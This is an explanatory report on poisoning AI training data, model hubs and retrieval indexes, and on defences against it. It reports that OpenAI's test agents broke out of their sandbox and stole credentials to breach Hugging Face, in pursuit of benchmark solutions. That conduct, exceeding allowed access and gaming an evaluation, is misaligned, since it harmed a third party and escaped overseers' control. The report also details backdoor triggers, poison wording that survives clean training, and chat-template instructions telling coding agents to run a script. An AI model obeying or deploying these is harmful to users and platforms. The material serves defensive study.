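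A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the attacker's image is on the site when maintainers first collect it, they will publish the hash of the poisoned image, and every later download of it will pass the check. If the site's owner then restored the real picture, the check would reject it. This could happen in practice. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Maintainers therefore need to compute the hashes when they first download the images, because hashes added to an old dataset are only as trustworthy as the copy used to compute them.

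### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles, called snapshots, and asks developers to use them instead of crawling the live site. A fixed copy prevents split-view poisoning because everyone downloads the same text. But a malicious edit included in a snapshot stays there even after volunteers have removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for attacks that exploit this.

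The attacker has to make the edit before the software copies the article, but late enough that nobody reverts it first. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will copy a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t′₀ the start of the previous one, and t′ the time at which the previous one copied the article. If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 09:40, one that starts at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:40. Most such predictions were within about half an hour of the researchers' best estimate of the true time.

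About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From this and the timing errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, the figure the PoisonedRAG paper cites. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because their snapshot times are more predictable.

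The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem and recommended two remedies. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Neither remedy would stop an edit too subtle for editors to notice.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. Even if an attacker poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, the poisoned documents would be only about 0.004% of the dataset. Whether that is enough to affect a model depends on whether the model responds to the share of poisoned documents or to their number.

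### 250 documents at every model size tested

Earlier experiments had mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

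The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger and write normally otherwise. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

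One hundred documents weren't enough to poison any model, but 250 worked at every size. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 already means visibly worse text. With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the larger models were no harder to poison.

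The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. For a model with P parameters, their share of the training data is

420,000 / (20 · P).

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
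| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, while the attacker's work stays the same. If poisoning took 0.1% of the data, an attack on the largest model would need about 155,000 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. The same 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that they would still be enough.

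The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share in the team's other tests. In one, they kept training an existing model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), another paper on fine-tuning, similarly concludes from earlier work that a few tens of poisoned samples are needed.

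Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it sounds, because their main difficulty has always been getting any text into a developer's dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make it longer. But one long page may not work as well as 250 separate documents. In the language-switching test, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned samples in a certain number of separate steps for the attack to work.

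### Getting past crawlers and filters

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. On the web, an attacker's text must first get past a crawler and several filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if the attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the comments in their saved copies with poisoned text, and ran the pages through the filters that Dolma 3 uses. The figures below apply their rates to 100,000 pages.

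| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

At this rate of about 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post on only about 6,300.

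Other features of the test make the attack look easier than it is. The estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, but some sites require a login or block bots. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, far less than the 1,680 tokens per document in the 250-document experiment, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish like that used in the 250-document experiment, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

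### After the clean training that follows

Developers turn a newly trained model into a chatbot or agent by training it further on examples they choose. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives this stage. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

Graf and colleagues tested a milder kind of manipulation, without a trigger. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from texts promoting one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After instruction training on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so little of the effect remained, though more of it remained in smaller models.

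In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a more dangerous backdoor that lasted much better. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's address whenever it saw a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training.

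The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command for 92.7% of test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. These rates are high partly because each agent had 32 attempts at each request, and one malicious command was enough to count. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in other text, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

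The wording of the poison made a large difference. The successful documents stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer. Documents that showed sample conversations of an assistant obeying the trigger produced a rate of only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a belief.

The 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents, so this is no evidence that 250 would be enough for harmful commands. In one run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. The later training, which Souly and colleagues' models did not have, may explain part of the difference. The result from a single run is also very uncertain, since another run with 50,000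 documents reached only 0.8%.

In the two 2026 studies, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the manipulation after clean training, while Hu and colleagues found that they kept more. These results may both be right, because the studies used different models and different later training, and one measured a general preference while the other measured a response to a specific trigger. Neither study repeated the gibberish experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

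### Poison that people have published

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. The only real match belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

There is now some evidence of deliberate poisoning on the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with intentional errors, and website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it. Others, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, mainly to waste their time.

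From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses that served such material: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit a blogger built, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. An earlier Nepenthes page also got into FineWeb, a published training dataset. It was the only one the researchers found in two monthly crawls, which together account for more than 443 million FineWeb documents.

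Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material, and a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to have had an effect. None of these studies documents a model in public use that an outsider has backdoored through its training data. The researchers planted every backdoor they measured in their own models. (The malicious dataset at Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked the computer that loaded it, not a model's training.)

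### Filters, source limits and the search for triggers

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the developer can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. Inspection helps only if the developer can recognise the poison. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of it. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The test assumed that someone had uploaded the code to a public repository.

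Results for Poison Fountain's text varied from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters, but the errors had little to do with this variation. A rule requiring most words to contain a letter caused most of the removals, and it removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. Punctuation mattered more than meaning for tarpit pages too. Nonsense pages built to resemble the blogger's passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time, but only 16.4% of the time without punctuation at the ends of their paragraphs.

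Deduplication removes copies of the same text, so it works against attackers who reuse their pages. It removed most of the blogger's tarpit, which had served the same few pages under many addresses. But it removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, which constantly generate new text. It also made no difference to Graf and colleagues' planted comments.

Developers can also limit where their data comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot newly added text. These measures don't depend on recognising poison, but they would also remove a lot of useful discussion. Zhang and colleagues suggest excluding addresses publicly identified as sources of poison. This takes little effort, but any website can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain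 without announcing it.

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is harder, because its developer doesn't know the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching and fine-tuning tests, strings that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so a developer who tried similar strings could easily miss it. Standard benchmarks don't reveal backdoors either, just as they didn't reveal the medical misinformation other models had learned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Souly and colleagues list trigger detection as a subject for future work.

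Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, requiring a person's approval for risky ones, and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. Checking commands can stop a malicious download even if nobody finds the trigger. It would not help against a chatbot that has learned to recommend one company's products, because those recommendations look like ordinary answers.

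## Malicious uploads to Hugging Face in 2026

Many developers get datasets and models from Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish them. An upload can do harm before anyone trains on it. In July 2026, a dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In May and November, security researchers found model repositories that carried malware or hidden instructions.

### The July breach

Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload, for example so that visitors can search them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in this processing and run code on one of the worker machines. From there the intruder gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

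The company had worked out that an AI agent system carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that it had been testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards. Without instruction from any person, the agents broke out of their test environment and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the benchmark.

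*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI. They depended on OpenAI for access, but Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs itself.

Articles from the first days therefore describe an unknown attacker. Some technical details also changed when Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that timeline at length.

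| | Hugging Face's account of 16 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An AI agent system, model unknown | OpenAI's models, during a test |
| Weakness in the loader | Ran code supplied with the dataset | Returned the worker's own files, including access tokens |
| Weakness in the template | Ran code | Ran code |
| Aim | Not given | Solutions to the benchmark |
| Customers' content | Still under investigation | Five datasets, apparently related to the benchmark |

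So only one of the two weaknesses allowed code to run. The count of five datasets includes only customers' content. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the agents had left their tools and the data they had stolen. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes live credentials that any visitor could have copied, and a file with 55 pieces of Hugging Face's internal configuration. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets.

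The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI says most already had the answers they needed, but many kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this.

### A dataset with harmless rows

A dataset uploaded to Hugging Face can include a configuration that specifies which files the hub's software should load and how. Part of the configuration can be a template, which is text with placeholders that the software fills in. In a template injection, the attacker writes an expression in the template, and the software evaluates it as code.

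A reviewer who read all 1,000 questions would not find the code in them. The hub also has to load a dataset before it can display the rows, so the code may already have run by the time a reviewer sees them. The loader weakness would be just as hard to spot in the rows. Some data formats let a file refer to data stored elsewhere, and the loader followed such a reference to the worker's own files, so the secrets that came back were never in the upload.

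Filters for poisoned training text have the same gap, because they examine the text a model would learn from and not the dataset's configuration. A safe configuration also doesn't show that the rows are free of poison.

### Resource development without a human attacker

OpenAI's agents did some of what MITRE ATLAS calls resource development. One took over a test application on another company's cloud platform, which became a base for the attack. On 10 July another gathered 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access that were exposed on the public internet. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers the next day, whereas attackers who plant a web page or register an invented package name may wait months for a victim.

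The agents were less obviously an adversary. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI published excerpts in which some agents carried on after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. But HiddenLayer found that the recovered tools went well beyond a search for benchmark solutions, and found nothing in them to distinguish the agents from an attacker with broader aims.

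"Adversary" is a fair description for a defender, who faces the same stolen credentials and clean-up whatever the motive. The word is misleading about responsibility, though. No one set out to harm Hugging Face, but OpenAI chose to run the test with weaker safeguards and without the monitoring that, by its own account, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Schneier asks why nobody has charged the company under US computer crime law. The case is also hard to classify in ATLAS, whose top maturity label requires a real incident involving a threat actor, because it's unclear whether a company's own test agents count as one.

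### A false OpenAI release and five altered models

The uploads found in May and November targeted people who download models. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an account called Open-OSS then published a repository that copied the model's name and OpenAI's description.

The original analysis is HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, dated 7 May 2026. Unlike the real page, the false one told users to run a start-up script. The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing the user. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On other systems, it failed silently. HiddenLayer also found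 six repositories from another account with nearly the same script.

The November files needed no separate script. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and reported five malicious ones. They used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and a chat template, the code that assembles each prompt.

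Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. The attacker had attached a Windows trojan to the end of the file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models doesn't read. On 26 November the attacker changed the template so that the model began every reply with a command to extract and start the trojan. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that chatting with the model was not enough to infect a user, who also had to run the command.

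The other three models contained no trojan, but their templates contained an instruction for coding agents with command-line access to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the instruction took effect when a user typed "What is". Düzgün could not establish what the script did.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not the share of malicious models on the hub. Düzgün's findings concern tampering with GGUF files, and the privacy-filter repository used a different method. The scan also missed anything that had already been removed.

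### Download counts and victims

Düzgün's title equates downloads with victims, and the press did the same in May. Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. In each case, something else had to happen after the download before anyone became a victim.

| Upload | Downloads shown | What still had to happen |
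|---|---|---|
| False privacy filter | About 244,000 | A person ran the script on Windows |
| Two Mir2k models | 1,946 | A person used the altered template, then ran the printed command on Windows |
| Three models aimed at agents | 482 | An agent with command-line access received the hidden instruction and obeyed it |

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the command that started it. At least some of the 1,946 downloads must have happened before that date, but the total doesn't show how many.

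Some downloads also come from people investigating the malware. 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, gives a total of 2,807 downloads for the five models by 29 November, up 379 in the two days after Düzgün published. Many of the later downloads probably came from researchers and security software fetching samples.

The privacy filter repository collected its 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten followed neither pattern. The names are good evidence that the likes were fake, but weaker evidence about the downloads, because there is no public list of the accounts that downloaded the repository. Counting the actual victims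 would require data from infected machines or the attacker's server, which HiddenLayer does not provide.

Faked popularity helps attackers because it moves a repository up the rankings. This repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, where people who had never searched for it could find it. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a larger operation in late November. The attackers created at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face and linked them to 1,559 GitHub repositories. They also traded about 340,000 GitHub stars among their own accounts, or roughly 200 per repository, which is enough to make an unknown tool look established.

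Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face in October. Aikido had no visitor data and said it could not tell how many people had entered passwords.

### Protecting the machines that open uploads

The worker in the July attack held credentials that gave access to the rest of the system. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that any machine that processes outside data needs the same controls as one that automatically builds and tests other people's software. On an isolated worker without those credentials, a dataset could still have run code and the loader could still have returned files, but the attacker would have gained little from either.

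Isolation can also fail, so every service a worker can reach has to withstand an attack from that worker. OpenAI's agents started in an isolated environment and got out through a package service that OpenAI had let them use.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. Quick expiry protects against strangers who find a credential later, but it helps less against an agent that works this fast. One cloud credential that HiddenLayer found was valid for about six hours, and the agents had put it in a public repository within three. HiddenLayer also found a database credential with no expiry date.

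Some loading software runs code supplied with a model or dataset only if the user explicitly allows it. This default is sensible, and Hugging Face's first account suggested that it would have blocked half of the attack. The later account makes that doubtful, because both weaknesses were in the hub's own loader, which processed whatever the configuration specified. The setting also would not have protected anyone who followed the fake privacy filter's instructions and ran the script by hand.

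Rapid7 found attackers on Hugging Face installing remote-control malware through model files in Python's pickle format, which can run code when opened. The safetensors format prevents this because it stores weights without executable code. However, the chat template comes in a separate file and can still contain the same hidden instructions as the November models.

### Knowing which version, and whose

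A user can pin a model to one revision, identified by a hash of its contents. Someone who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept the dormant trojan but never received the template that activated it. Pinning the false privacy filter would not have kept its behaviour from changing, because the script fetched its command from another site, where the attacker could change it at any time.

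Pinning also helps with abandoned account names. A model's address combines its owner's name with the model's name. If an owner gives up an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, programs that still use the old address will download whatever the new owner puts there. A pinned revision would not exist in the new owner's repository, so the download would fail. Hive Security lists this attack, which it calls namespace hijacking, among five threats to model hubs. The 2026 uploads described here used other methods.

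Checking the publisher would have exposed the fake privacy filter, since OpenAI's real release is under the account "openai". This check is less useful for the many GGUF files that hobbyists convert or modify, because they have no official publisher to compare against. Someone other than the owner can also gain access to a verified account. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents collected had write access to existing accounts, so a familiar account name would not have shown who uploaded a file.

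### Scanning, and what the hub changed

ReversingLabs had earlier found two malicious pickle-based models that Hugging Face's scanner did not flag as unsafe. The November tampering should, in principle, be easier to detect. A scanner can look for any data after the weights without recognising the malware. This helps because the attacker had compressed the trojan in one of the two files. Düzgün released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that checks for such data and for suspicious templates without running the model. It can also write a clean copy.

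Templates are also short enough for people to read. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face, with only about 2,600 distinct templates among them. Staff could review that many by hand, but they would have to read the template in the downloaded file. An attacker can make the web page display a clean one, as Pillar Security warned in July 2025. A scanner for the whole hub would need a very low false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 10,000 repositories, it would flag about 327 harmless ones alongside Düzgün's five.

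Pillar Security reported the template problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, in June 2025 and was told that users were responsible for vetting models. The changes Hugging Face announced after the July breach concern its own servers. It closed the weaknesses in dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't explain whether the dataset-processing workers still hold credentials an intruder could use.

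Hugging Face took down the false privacy filter after HiddenLayer's report, and by 29 November it had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. Removing a model from Hugging Face does not remove copies elsewhere. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the five files still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models, with 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. Hubs that shared such hashes could block identical copies automatically, though an attacker could avoid the block by changing a single byte.

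## Controlling what enters an index and tracing what got in

The retailer can do little about what strangers publish on the web or upload to Hugging Face, but it decides what goes into its own index. After a wrong answer, it can also search that index for the passages that caused the error and delete them.

Suppose the retailer builds an assistant for its staff that indexes the staff wiki, supplier emails and a public dataset of product specifications. Each source needs its own rules.

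| | Staff wiki | Supplier emails | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Employees; only managers on policy pages | Senders on the supplier list | The dataset's contributors |
| What the software records | Author, time, page version | Sending address, time, whether the sender's domain passed authentication | Version, download date, hash |
| What waits for review | Changes to policy pages | The first email from a new address | Every new version |
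| What it may answer | Questions on company policy | Questions on orders and deliveries | Questions on product specifications |

Bank details still come only from the supplier database. The software has to enforce the last row by excluding the other sources before the retriever searches. Telling the model to ignore supplier emails on policy questions would be weaker, because an email could contain the opposite instruction. The software can also misclassify a question. If it treats "Can we still send back the March order?" as a question about deliveries, it will search the emails and miss the returns policy.

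### What a provenance record can show

The software can apply these rules only if it has a record of where each passage came from. RAND's *Data Provenance* cites an AI startup's observation that tracking of sources typically begins when a system takes in the data.

The record of a document's source has to stay attached when the document is split into chunks. The security company 8kSec points out that splitting text purely by length can put an attacker's sentences and trusted ones in the same chunk. It recommends splitting at document and section boundaries and labelling each chunk with exactly one source. Many systems also let neighbouring chunks overlap, so a planted sentence near a boundary can enter the index several times.

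The label must come from the ingestion software, since an attacker can write any author or date into a document. Kumar and Sahaym therefore kept such self-declared fields out of their filter, which relies on a source identifier assigned at ingestion. With this kind of label, a false document inside an email still counts as part of the email. The ingestion software can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) describes four such flaws in an open-source RAG chatbot. Their possible effects include poisoned answers and inaccurate ingestion.

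Digital signatures make the record harder to forge. A publisher signs each version with a private key, and the software uses the matching public key to check that the private key's holder approved this exact text. Like the hashes for image datasets, a signature reveals later changes but doesn't show that the content is true.

If someone steals a manager's password and changes the return period on the wiki from 30 to 90 days, the record will show a real employee as the author. A wiki that signs pages automatically will sign this one too. Review by a second person could stop the change. Once staff discover the theft, they can use the record to list every page the account has changed.

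An honest source can also copy a planted page. A supplier's newsletter might repeat a false recall notice from a fabricated website, much as a medical journal published a paper that cited the invented disease bixonimania. The newsletter would still have a genuine sender and a valid signature. Kumar and Sahaym exclude fluent falsehoods with legitimate provenance from the threats they consider. The retailer's rules would limit the damage because they don't allow the system to use supplier emails to answer questions about products.

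### Trust scores and limits on top-k places

The software can also give each source a trust score and rank its passages accordingly. In a simple version, a source with g accepted and b rejected documents gets the score

T = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

A new supplier starts with a trust score of 0.5. After 48 accepted emails the score is 49/50, or 0.98, and one planted email that reviewers later reject lowers it only to 49/51, or about 0.96. An attacker can therefore build trust with harmless emails first. A steeper penalty would fix this, but it would also let an attacker do more damage by getting an honest supplier's emails rejected. Kumar and Sahaym list such rejections among an attacker's possible aims. They include a trust score in their filter but don't claim that it detects poisoning.

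Limiting how many top-k places one source can fill helps against attacks that plant several passages. In the earlier example, five forum posts about 90-day returns pushed the returns policy out of the top five. If each forum account could fill only one place, the model would see one planted post alongside the policy, the help page and two passages that don't answer the question. In the PoisonedRAG tests, a single planted passage succeeded about half as often as five.

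The same limit would backfire if it applied to the retailer's own pages. The policy and the help page both come from the retailer, so it would remove one of them, leaving one passage that gives 30 days and one that gives 90. The limit should therefore cover only sources that outsiders can write to.

An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an identity provider prevents this, and state that their system doesn't. Staff logins may prevent it on a wiki, but a forum with free registration has no such protection. Limiting the whole forum to one place in the results would work however many accounts the attacker opened, but employees would see fewer useful threads.

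### How RAGForensics traces a wrong answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which they call the first system for tracing planted passages in RAG. A user reports a question and the wrong answer it received. The system retrieves the top five passages for that question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It removes the passages the model flags and retrieves again, until it has five that the model doesn't flag.

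Suppose an attacker has posted eight times about 90-day returns. The first round finds five of the posts. The other three then move up into the top five, and the second round finds them. The third round finds only clean passages, and the search ends.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO against both versions of PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection attack, with 50 successful cases for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. It missed up to 4.7% of the planted passages when an attacker who knew the system disguised them by adding the correct answer.

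### RAGOrigin: more evidence per passage

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, presents a successor, RAGOrigin. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and has the model answer from each group of five in turn. It stops when at least half of the groups tested so far have not produced the wrong answer. With the eight forum posts, the first two groups would probably produce "90 days" and the next two would not, so RAGOrigin would examine 20 passages.

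It then scores each passage u in three ways. ES is the passage's similarity to the question according to the retriever. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question together. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and takes their mean:

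RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

Finally, K-means splits the passages into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

The team tested both systems on 100 successful cases of each attack. In these tests, Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison all make a system refuse to answer. The table gives the results on NQ.

| Attack | Planted passages RAGForensics missed | Attack success after its clean-up | Planted passages RAGOrigin missed | Attack success after its clean-up |
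|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in these planted passages mislead the language model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. RAGOrigin doesn't ask a model to judge each passage. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages in the main tests on NQ and HotpotQA. That rate would matter more in a filter for the whole index, but RAGOrigin typically examines only a few dozen passages per report. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

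The near-perfect results probably depend partly on the copied question at the front of the test passages. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 of the planted texts they checked from RAGOrigin's evaluation and in none of 9,500 clean ones. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores rise as a passage gets closer to the question. In one test, a planted instruction was meant to suppress the third score, and RAGOrigin still found the passages because the other two stayed high. Neither tracer was evaluated with the copied question removed. RAGForensics was also tested with at least five planted passages per question, so its results don't cover attacks that need only one.

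### When nobody reports the answer, or someone reports a true one

Both tracers need a user to report the wrong answer. An employee who believes the false return period won't report it, so an attacker can make a report less likely by choosing a plausible falsehood. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which looks for signs of a planted answer without knowing the answer in advance. In its developers' own comparison, TRACE detected planted documents better than RAGForensics and took less time on average.

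A false report can also cause a tracer to flag legitimate documents. If an attacker reports the correct answer, 30 days, as an error, RAGForensics will look for passages that lead to that answer and may flag the returns policy. The RAGOrigin paper acknowledges this danger for both systems and recommends that a person check the findings.

Some wrong answers also have nothing to do with an attack. RAGOrigin's developers suggest asking the model the same question without any retrieved passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. This check recognised 97% of the errors unrelated to attacks that they collected, but it would not recognise an error caused by an outdated wiki page. K-means also always produces a higher-scoring group, even when nobody has planted anything. A flagged passage therefore needs correction or removal, but it isn't proof of an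 attack.

### Cleaning up, in order

Suppose an employee reports that the assistant gave a return period of 90 days. The retailer would respond in the following order.

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Save the question, the answer and the retrieved passages | The attacker edits the source, and nobody can tell what the model read |
| 2. Identify the planted passages | Staff delete one, and others take its place |
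| 3. Remove them and their copies | The next crawl or a quoted reply brings the text back |
| 4. Clear cached answers and stored memories | The assistant repeats "90 days" without searching the index |
| 5. Rebuild the affected embeddings | The index keeps vectors for text that no longer exists |
| 6. Ask the affected questions again | Nobody notices that an earlier step failed |

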